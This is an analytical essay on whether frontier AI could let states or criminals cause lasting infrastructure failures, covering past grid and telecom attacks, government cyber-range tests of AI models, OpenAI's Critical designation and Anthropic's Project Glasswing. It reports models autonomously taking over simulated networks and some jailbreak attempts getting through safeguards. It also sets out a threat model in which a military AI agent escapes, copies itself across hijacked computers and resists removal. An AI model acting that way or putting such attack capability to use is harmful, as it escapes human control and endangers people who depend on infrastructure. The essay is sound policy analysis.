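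| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | No customers lost power or heat | No outage | No public figure | Operators had to repair or replace damaged controllers |

In 2015 Russian hackers took over the computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers remotely while the operators watched. They also corrupted equipment at the substations so that nobody could close the breakers from the control room. Crews drove out and closed them by hand, which kept the outage short. A utility without manual controls would have taken longer to restore power.

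NotPetya did far more economic damage, although it didn't shut down a power grid. Russian military hackers hid the program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It then spread by itself through company networks and made computers unusable. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Most of this came from lost business and ruined office computers at companies such as Maersk and the drug maker Merck, many of them far from Ukraine.

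Criminals seeking a ransom used a single leaked password to get into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and panic buying then emptied many petrol stations. So hackers can cause a regional shortage without touching the operational technology that controls physical equipment, especially if the public panics.

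The December 2023 attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, is the clearest case of hackers causing a large outage that lasted for days. Ukraine's security service said Russian hackers had been inside the company's systems since at least May, and in December they wiped thousands of its servers. Millions of people lost phone and internet service, and some could not receive air-raid warnings. Kyivstar restored its services within about a week, which suggests that wiping computers, even on this scale, does not cause permanent failure.

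In Poland the attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a heating and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported that the attackers destroyed software on control equipment at the farms. The operators lost remote contact with the farms, but the farms kept producing electricity. The attackers also tried to wipe computers at the heating plant and failed. They clearly wanted to do damage in midwinter, and Poland was somewhat lucky that they did not do more.

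### Why hackers have achieved less than people feared

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. This is because they have to make the victim's own machines do the damage before the victim notices. Hackers who hurry learn less about the target and are more likely to fail. Doing more damage takes more preparation and increases the risk of discovery. A program that spreads by itself can do a lot of damage quickly, but the hackers can't choose who suffers it.

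He tested this on Russian operations against Ukraine. The 2015 power cut took more than a year to prepare and lasted a few hours, while the 2016 attack took more than two years to prepare and cut power for about an hour. Dragos later concluded that the 2016 attackers had also tried to disable the devices that protect equipment from damage, which could have caused a much longer outage, but that they had made mistakes. NotPetya was quick and intense, but it got so far out of control that it also infected Russian companies.

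Maschmeyer studied only a few operations, all by the same country against the same neighbour. The later attack on Kyivstar was both intense and well controlled, but it took the hackers at least seven months. It therefore fits his theory fairly well, since the theory allows for very damaging attacks when the attacker has plenty of time. Anything that shortened the preparation, as AI might, would make such attacks easier.

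In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared the timing of cyberattacks in Ukraine with the timing of the fighting, and found that the cyberattacks had no measurable effect on it. Russia had an even better chance to affect the fighting by hacking when it invaded in 2022. About an hour before the invasion began, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's armed forces relied on, but Ukraine kept fighting. When Russia later tried to black out Ukrainian cities, it mainly used missiles and drones, which wreck transformers and power stations.

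### Would a war with China be different?

People who worry about Volt Typhoon reply that China's access is meant for a war that has not happened, so the lack of disruption so far proves little. This is a strong reply, and Maschmeyer's theory partly supports it. If preparation takes years, a government that prepares in peacetime can strike quickly in a war, and Volt Typhoon had access to some networks for at least five years.

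Ukraine's experience may not carry over to the United States. Russia could bomb Ukrainian power stations, so it had little need to hack them. China could not bomb power stations in Ohio without an enormous escalation, so hacking might be its only practical way to reach them. China might also need much less from an attack than Russia did. The Cipher Brief's *America Is Digitally Fragile* describes a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan in which power, hospitals, water and banking falter before the first American aircraft takes off. Even an outage of a few days could help China if the outage delayed ships and aircraft at the right ports and bases.

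But access gained in peacetime can be lost when utilities replace equipment, change passwords or find the intruder. Once China uses its access in one place, defenders everywhere will start looking for the same methods, so Chinese commanders would probably have to use most of it at once or risk losing it. Fear of American retaliation might also lead them to keep the access as a threat instead of using it.

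A lasting national failure would also require damage of a kind hackers have rarely caused. When the grid failed across most of Spain and Portugal in April 2025, for reasons unrelated to hacking, engineers restored nearly all the power by the next morning because the equipment was still intact. To keep a country dark for weeks, attackers would have to destroy large transformers or generators in many places, or keep getting back in as fast as engineers made repairs. American researchers showed in a 2007 test that hacking can destroy such equipment when they wrecked a large diesel generator using only remote commands to its circuit breakers. But they attacked a single machine and knew exactly how it worked.

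Accidents can also look like attacks. In November 2026, outages hit American banks, government networks and air travel within a short period, while hackers linked to Iran were already targeting American infrastructure. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that maintenance and technical changes had caused the outages, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* (2026). The outages disrupted far more of the country than the July attacks on water did.

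The record therefore supports part of the first premise. Several governments can cause local outages, and Russia has caused at least one that lasted for days and affected millions of people. China has probably prepared to do something similar to the United States in a war. It might be able to do much worse, but the public evidence does not show that it can cause a lasting national failure. The strongest versions of the infrastructure argument depend on AI making such a failure possible.

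## How much does frontier AI add to an attacker's power?

AI already lets hackers break into computer networks faster and more cheaply, and in tests the best models have taken over a well-protected company network without human help. But nobody has shown publicly that AI can wreck physical equipment through a network, or keep a country's power off for weeks. There is therefore good evidence that frontier AI materially helps adversaries break into networks, but the claim that it would help them cause a lasting national failure is still mostly conjecture.

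### The stages of an attack

Hackers who want to cut off a city's water supply must get through roughly five stages. The evidence that AI helps is much stronger for the first three than for the last two.

1. Find a flaw in software that the utility uses. Models do this well, even in real products where nobody has planted a flaw for them to find.
2. Get into the network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise since September 2026 in attacks where AI tools probed systems connected to the internet and exploited their weaknesses, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.
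3. Move through the network and take control of more of its computers. Several models have done this in simulations.
4. Reach the operational technology that runs the pumps. At least one model has done this, in a simulation without defenders.
5. Cause a physical effect and keep it going. There is no good public evidence that AI can do this.

Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University made a similar distinction before any of the 2026 tests. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), they went through a standard seven-stage model of a cyberattack and found AI tools for every stage except the last, in which the intruder carries out the mission. Some of their examples came from real hackers. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had confirmed that Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean units were using language models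 to process stolen mailboxes and outline the structure of networks.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the most detailed evidence on the middle stages. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

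Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

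AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, matters more for infrastructure because it simulates an industrial control system, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack control systems. The newer version was the first model to succeed on the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Three successes in one simulation are thin evidence, but they make it hard to argue that AI can't attack control systems.

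Both ranges were easier than a real utility. They began after the intruder had gained access, and they had no active defenders or defensive tools. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Without that penalty, the success rates overstate how well the model would do against a real utility, because a model that fails in a simulation can try again. A failed attempt on a real network might alert the defenders, who could then remove the intruder and warn other utilities.

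AISI also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own. It uses smaller exercises, each testing a skill such as finding a weakness in a website, and estimates how long an expert would need for each. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

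In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow to nearly three times its length at the earlier rate and almost six times at the later one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they had started a new one.

The 4.7-month estimate is fairly robust, since leaving out any single model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar figure of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. But the exercises are now too easy to measure the newest models well. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited how much computing it could use. A longer horizon also does not translate directly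 into more damage, because it measures how much expert labour a model can replace, and a government with plenty of skilled hackers could already do a 20-hour job.

### The hardened network

AISI dealt with some of these weaknesses by building a harder range, and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the office network of a company that does sensitive research, not a power station. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route for an intruder to find.

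The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without instructions from AISI on how to do it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that the models solved it the first time it was used.

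Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A security consultant might charge $168 for an hour or so of work. AISI also observed the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

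Help Net Security lists many ways the test still differed from a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards were off. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team to notice the intruder and respond. AISI had disabled an important Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was also small and had no real users.

A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside. This seriously limits what the results show about a criminal starting without existing access. It matters less for China, since Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that spent years inside American utilities, already had such access.

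AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". A bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could all improve them. Peter Haigh of the NCSC wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The models could probably do even better on that network, but a good security team could probably make it much harder for them.

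But many utilities do not have a good security team. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks on their own. A small water company that cannot afford overnight network monitoring looks more like AISI's undefended ranges than like a bank.

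### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

On 7 August, while GPT-6 Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, based on internal tests and expert assessments. In September, Astra became the first model that OpenAI treats as Critical in this field.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The level below, High, covers models that automate attacks on reasonably well-protected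 targets or remove other bottlenecks to large-scale hacking.

Zero Energy supports the designation on the second ground, because the models received only a goal and worked out new techniques for reaching it. The evidence on the first ground is more mixed. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of models, set Astra to work on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

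| Difficulty of the task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra was far better than its predecessor but solved none of the most difficult tasks. It also did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so what people find difficult may be a poor guide to what a model can break. A defender can't assume that a system is safe just because human experts consider it a hard target.

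OpenAI's definition of Critical concerns breaking into hardened systems. Hackers who have broken in still have to produce a physical effect, so the designation does not mean that Astra can shut down a power grid. The designation is also OpenAI's own judgement. The company has some reason to exaggerate the danger, since a dangerous model sounds powerful, and some reason to play it down, since the designation brings burdensome restrictions. The British results are better evidence because AISI does not sell Astra.

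OpenAI's safeguards keep ordinary users from getting these abilities in full. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, though OpenAI also monitors users and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. These measures would not restrain a government that had stolen the model or trained its own.

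### Did Mythos break into America's classified systems?

Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that the AI model Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He was arguing for compulsory testing of models before release, and attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

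If this were literally true, it would be strong evidence for the second premise, since classified networks should be much harder to enter than a water company's. But an American official gave a more modest account in Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during a joint exercise by Anthropic and the intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

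Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later said that the quotation should not be taken literally. He wrote that the result surely depended on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions, and that he regretted not adding caveats. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports his correction and explains that the government was testing its own defences and no outsider had broken in. The testers presumably began with access that a foreign hacker would first have to gain.

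More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives raised a different doubt in a letter to the Trump administration. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of them regularly used other models, including open ones, for security work. They wanted the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models, which gave them a reason to play down the danger. But if they were right, the threat is less unusual than Warner suggested but more widespread, because attackers could use other models for much of the same work.

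Warner's account therefore adds little to the published tests, because it is second-hand and nobody has released details that would let outsiders judge it. The official's version is still worrying, because in it a model quickly found weaknesses in some of the most sensitive computers in the United States. The published tests give a better idea of what a model can do with such weaknesses.

### Could a military AI agent cause a catastrophe?

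Dubber and Lazar make the most developed case that AI hacking could be catastrophic. They focus on military AI cyber agents, which would plan and carry out attacks with no human in charge. In 2025 they saw no public evidence that anyone had used one.

First, such an agent is feasible. Most of its parts exist, and the remaining work is mainly to combine them under a reliable planning system. Second, governments will want one, because threatening to cut off a country's electricity, fuel or water is a powerful means of coercion. A small state without nuclear weapons could also use an agent as a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government. States that fear falling behind may deploy agents before testing them properly.

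Third, an agent that escaped would be extremely hard to remove. It could copy itself around the world, spread the parts of its model over many computers and replace any that defenders found. Defenders could not be certain they had removed it until they had found every fragment. Dubber and Lazar think removing it completely might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

The 2026 tests make the first step much more plausible. The second is more doubtful for a country like China, which would want to choose the moment and the target of an attack. After NotPetya spread back to Russian companies, few governments would want a more capable version they could not recall. Dubber and Lazar's point about haste partly answers this doubt, because governments sometimes deploy weapons they do not fully control. An agent could also escape during development.

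They admit that the third step faces serious engineering problems. A model spread over hijacked computers in many countries would run slowly and unreliably, and they expect such an agent to lag a few years behind what is possible today. They also answer the objection that such a large program would be easy to spot. Thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without being detected quickly, and an agent could put its full model only on powerful, neglected machines and leave tiny programs elsewhere.

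The argument is weakest where it moves from infected computers to broken infrastructure. Dubber and Lazar reply to doubts about reliability by pointing out that computer networks are easier for software to interpret than a battlefield, because network traffic follows well-defined rules. They note that two simple programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017, but that was mostly to office computers. Their longest worked example, in which an agent wipes an election commission's servers, also requires no control over machinery.

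Machinery is harder to attack, partly because every plant is different. Two water companies may use the same controller, one to run a pump and the other a chemical feed, so a command that floods one plant may do nothing at the other. AI could help hackers learn these differences. An agent could study a plant's manuals, much as the agent in the election example reads stolen documents to find out when the commission prints its voter lists, then attacks just before. But manuals are often out of date, and hackers cannot rehearse on live equipment without risking discovery.

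Safety systems are another obstacle. Many plants have separate devices that shut a machine down before it destroys itself, and some, such as pressure relief valves, may contain no software. When hackers tampered with the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, they triggered an automatic shutdown, and the plant survived. A shutdown is still an outage, so these systems are better at preventing failures that last weeks than ones that last hours. Hackers can also disable some of them. Those who attacked American water systems in July switched off some alarms and automatic shutdowns.

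Staff can also run equipment by hand, as they did in Braham, Minnesota. This works well for one pump in a small town, but it would be much harder for a national grid over several weeks, with exhausted crews and unreliable telephones. Dubber and Lazar themselves recommend manual controls and backups that do not depend on computers, and say many operators lack them because of cost or too much trust in their outer defences.

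Dubber and Lazar give little reason to think that AI makes it much easier to destroy large equipment in many places. Their self-repairing agent would be better suited to the other way to cause a lasting national failure, which is to keep undoing the repairs. The Ukrainian mobile operator Kyivstar might have needed far more than a week to recover in 2023 if something had kept wiping its servers as soon as engineers rebuilt them. Engineers could still disconnect a plant and run it in isolation if they had kept the means to do so.

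### More attackers, faster attacks or worse ones?

So far AI has changed the speed and scale of hacking more than anything else. According to International Business Times UK, the NCSC found that the AI-assisted attacks since September were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but did not exploit new kinds of weakness or give hackers powers that ordinary attackers lacked. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals.

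Attackers can do a great deal of harm through familiar weaknesses. In large British organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four well-known ways, such as a deceptive email or the misuse of a valid account, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The energy sector still relies on many old systems that were never meant to be connected to the internet. AI can search for these weaknesses continuously across thousands of organisations.

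The damage so far has been limited. In late November an attack disrupted some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, but benefits and pensions were paid as normal. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, though the government has not identified them. The NCSC expects worse and more frequent attacks, and considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure in Britain by 2028. This forecast does not extend to a national blackout.

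The number of capable attackers will probably grow next. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months previously. Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run. AISI cautions that its finding does not show whether they will match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Haigh expects open models to reach Astra's level during 2027. A criminal gang could then have skills that only a few governments had in 2025.

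The evidence is weakest on the severity of a single attack. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that many scholars consider the effects of past cyberattacks small and reversible. He also describes critical infrastructure systems as complex, varied and numerous, which makes it hard to defend them all well. Their variety also makes it hard for an attacker to disable them all at once.

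More attacks could mean more severe harm, however, if AI let hackers prepare attacks on many plants at the same time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a specialist needs twelve months to prepare an attack on one power station, eight for the office network and four for the control system. If AI reduced the first eight months to almost nothing, thirty specialists could prepare about ninety attacks a year, up from thirty. That would be a serious increase, but the four months of work on each control system would still limit the number of attacks. If AI could do that work too, the number of specialists would hardly limit it. The public evidence that AI can do so is still Mythos Preview's three successes on Cooling Tower.

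China already has skilled hackers, so it has less to gain from AI's expertise than Iran or a criminal gang does. But it may have the most to gain from AI's labour, because a war over Taiwan would give it a reason to attack many American plants in the same week.

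## Does having the best AI protect a country's infrastructure?

Having the best AI gives a country time to find and fix software flaws before its enemies can exploit them. Mozilla has used that time well to protect Firefox, a browser that updates itself. Water and power companies benefit much less because they install fixes slowly. A lead might also deter attacks, but probably not by much, since the United States can already retaliate in many ways.

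### What defenders have done with their head start

Project Glasswing is the best real test so far of giving defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Within about a month they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which many websites rely on for speed and protection, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In June Anthropic opened the project to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

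Mozilla had the clearest success. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 flaws found in Firefox in two weeks using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla considered 14 of them highly severe. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla then found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser. It could move quickly because it controls the code, employs the engineers and can send a new version to its users automatically.

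Few other defenders have all three advantages. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone may read and reuse the code of such projects, and volunteers often maintain it. The table takes Anthropic's May count from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) and its November count from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
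|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the flaws they had reviewed by November, so most of the reported flaws are probably real. Human work limits how fast they can be fixed, since someone has to check each flaw, write a report and design a repair that doesn't break anything else. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

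Some of the unrepaired flaws are less serious than Anthropic's early announcements implied. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of a sample critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. The security writer Bruce Schneier also thinks there is "something fishy about the data", and in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* he objects to Anthropic's refusal to release the details. Anthropic has good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but without them outsiders cannot check much of its account.

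Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November the company had traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but attackers would also have used few of the flaws if the head start had worked and defenders had repaired them in time.

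At least one serious flaw on the dashboard is in open62541, open-source code that industrial machines use to exchange data. A fix protects a water plant only after the maintainers write it, the equipment manufacturer includes it in a product update, and the plant installs the update. The dashboard can only show whether the maintainers have written the fix.

### How much is a seven-month lead worth?

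How much a lead in AI protects infrastructure depends heavily on how quickly defenders fix flaws. If defenders get a powerful model L months before attackers do, and fix half of the remaining flaws every h months, the share of flaws still open when attackers catch up is 2^(-L/h).

The three half-lives in the table are invented. The seven-month lead is Chris McGuire's estimate of the American lead, and the 18-month lead is what he thinks stricter export controls could achieve. The three-month lead is what the seven-month lead would shrink to for the next model if American companies slowed down by four months and China did not.

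| Half-life of flaws | 3-month lead | 7-month lead | 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12.5% still open | under 1% | under 0.001% |
| 12 months | 84% | 67% | 35% |
| 36 months | 94% | 87% | 71% |

A defender that repairs half of its remaining flaws every month can fix nearly all of them in seven months. A defender that takes three years to repair half will still have most of its flaws after 18 months, so even the lead that McGuire hopes for would leave it badly exposed. The share of flaws repaired depends only on the ratio of the lead (L) to the repair half-life (h). If the slower defender cut its half-life from 36 months to 14, it could repair as much in seven months as it previously could in 18. A government could therefore pay for more repair work instead of seeking a longer lead.

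Measured repair times vary about as widely as the invented ones. Browsers mostly update themselves within days or weeks. A 2020 study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found that organisations took 36 days to fix half the flaws on their Windows machines, but 369 days on network equipment such as routers and printers. In *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, Wang and colleagues (2017) tracked more than 100,000 industrial devices on the internet and found that fewer than 30 per cent had moved to a repaired version within 60 days of a flaw being announced. If repairs continued at a steady pace, the half-life would be at least four months.

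Plant operators often have to wait for a scheduled shutdown to install updates, because a faulty update could stop the pumps, as a hacker could. Tuskira, a security company, estimates that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw and an installed repair in a typical business, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). Testing an ordinary software package takes two to six weeks of that, and parts built into equipment take longer.

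Anthropic wrote in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, but this average presumably leaves out bugs that nobody had patched yet, which would make repairs look faster than they are. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those bugs, 61 per cent would still have been open after more than five months. At that rate, it would take over seven months to patch half of them. The real time may be somewhat shorter, because maintainers release some patches quietly and some of the reports were mistaken. These figures cover only the time it takes to write a patch, and utilities then need more time to install it.

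The formula overstates the risk in one respect, since sensible defenders fix the most dangerous flaws first, but understates it in three others. Some old controllers will never get a fix because their manufacturers no longer support them. The formula also counts time only from when a defender gets the model, and most small utilities were not among Anthropic's partners. Finally, an intruder may need only one way in, so fixing two-thirds of a network's flaws doesn't necessarily make it two-thirds safer.

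### Can a repair help the attacker?

When a company releases a patch, attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw it fixed, then attack everyone who has not yet installed it. Anthropic attributes a large fraction of the real harm from hacking to such flaws, which are public but fixed by only some users.

AI has made it much quicker to turn a published software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview did this within hours for recently announced flaws in Firefox and Windows, for about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. A head start in AI could therefore leave a utility that is slow to install patches worse off. If a flaw in its software becomes public in May and it installs the patch the following spring, attackers have most of a year to use a weakness they might never have found on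 their own.

This is a serious objection to relying on a head start, but it depends on whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Anthropic increasingly thinks they would. From January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, because when one model finds a bug, another is now more likely to find it too, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Google's Project Zero security team will also move to 30 days by January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026).

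Anthropic expects repairs to critical infrastructure to take longer than 30 days and will agree on a separate timetable with the manufacturers. This is sensible, but if other models are finding the same flaws, attackers can exploit them before the repairs are finished. The best model's lead in finding a particular bug may also be much shorter than its lead on a general test of AI ability, since a weaker model may happen to find the same bug.

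### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

If AI helps defenders more than attackers, a country could be safe without leading in AI, because its defenders would benefit even if both sides had the same models. If AI helps attackers more, a lead matters more but may protect the country less.

Researchers disagreed about the balance between cyber offense and defense long before the current AI models. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton argued that it depends on the skills and organisation of the two sides, not on technology alone. She concluded that Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. AI could overturn that result by making skilled labour cheap, but labour would become cheap for defenders as well as attackers.

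In Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's model of attacks on software, from *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), increased investment by both sides helps attackers when both are spending little and helps defenders when both are spending a lot.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side has the same chance of finding any one of them. Attackers can use only the flaws that they find and the defenders miss. If both sides find 10 per cent of the flaws, attackers can expect 9 usable ones. If both find half, the number rises to 25. If both find 90 per cent, it falls back to 9, because the defenders miss so few. Better AI that helps both sides find more flaws would therefore increase the danger at first and reduce it later.

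That good outcome depends on defenders repairing the flaws they find. If they repair only half of them, the attackers' expected number of usable flaws rises from about 10 to about 38 and then to about 50, and it keeps rising no matter how good both sides get at searching. Browsers may therefore pass through the dangerous period fairly quickly, while power stations remain in it for years. The model also leaves out new code, which constantly adds flaws.

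Some researchers think defenders can keep up only by building AI that attacks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shortage of skilled hackers used to protect most organisations, since nobody would spend months tailoring an attack to a small company. AI removes that protection because an agent can try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, which lets an attacker make money even if most attempts fail.

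Zhuo and colleagues add that refusals and other safeguards cannot stop someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. They therefore argue that defenders should train agents to find and exploit real flaws, so that defenders can predict which flaws attackers will use. They would keep these agents inside closely audited test networks and use the findings to train other agents that can only defend.

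This is the best technical case for continuing to develop hacking abilities. A defender with 1,000 possible flaws and time to fix 50 needs to know which ones an attacker can use, and the surest way to find out is to try them. But this case supports specialised training and better tests, which companies could pursue with existing models instead of building a more powerful general one. Zhuo and colleagues also assume an attacker who wants profit and has no government backing, so their case has little to do with a lead over China.

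### Is America more exposed than China?

The United States may need a lead in AI more than China does because its infrastructure is harder to defend, according to a Foreign Affairs article of September 2026 that the Azerbaijani news site Minval summarised in Russian. China's government controls most of the country's infrastructure centrally, and its internet censorship barriers also help keep American hackers out. In the United States, thousands of companies and towns own the infrastructure and defend it unevenly, and the law stops the government from monitoring their networks as closely as Beijing monitors China's. China can therefore attack with more confidence that it would survive the response.

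An earlier Foreign Affairs essay, *China Is Winning the Cyberwar*, attributed the same difference to the two countries' systems of government. The new article adds that AI will probably widen the gap, because overall it helps attackers more than defenders. If both countries had equally good AI, the United States would lose more from Chinese attacks than China would from American ones. The United States might therefore need better AI than China just to make the two sides even.

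The argument is plausible, but the evidence about China's defences is thin. In 2022 a hacker offered to sell what he claimed were Shanghai police records on a billion people, which suggests that Chinese government systems can be breached. American intelligence agencies also keep their successful break-ins secret, so outsiders mostly hear about break-ins against Americans. Central control carries a risk too, because an intruder who gets into a national system may be able to do more damage than one who gets into the system of a single American town.

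Even if the argument is right, the article's remedies do not require a longer lead. It recommends using the best available models to test the power stations and grids that serve large cities and military bases. It also recommends that utilities build "digital twins", detailed computer copies of their plants, so that they can test attacks without touching the real equipment. These would help officials identify weaknesses that might stop a grid or water plant for more than 24 hours, which American officials could not do quickly in 2022, when they feared Russian sabotage.

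The main obstacles are legal and financial, and a better AI model would not remove them. A utility that looks for flaws may find one that it can't afford to fix, and then face a fine or a lawsuit for negligence. Gold Eagle is an American programme in which AI developers, security firms and infrastructure operators share information about flaws with the government. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says companies may hold back for fear of similar consequences unless Congress protects them from liability.

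### Would a lead deter an attack?

The threat of retaliation deters a government only if it expects the victim to identify it as the attacker and to be able and willing to hurt it in return. A lead in AI could help American hackers get into Chinese networks and might help investigators trace an attack, but it would not make a president more willing to risk a wider war. The United States can already respond with sanctions, missiles or its existing hackers, so a lead in AI would strengthen deterrence only if it added something these lack.

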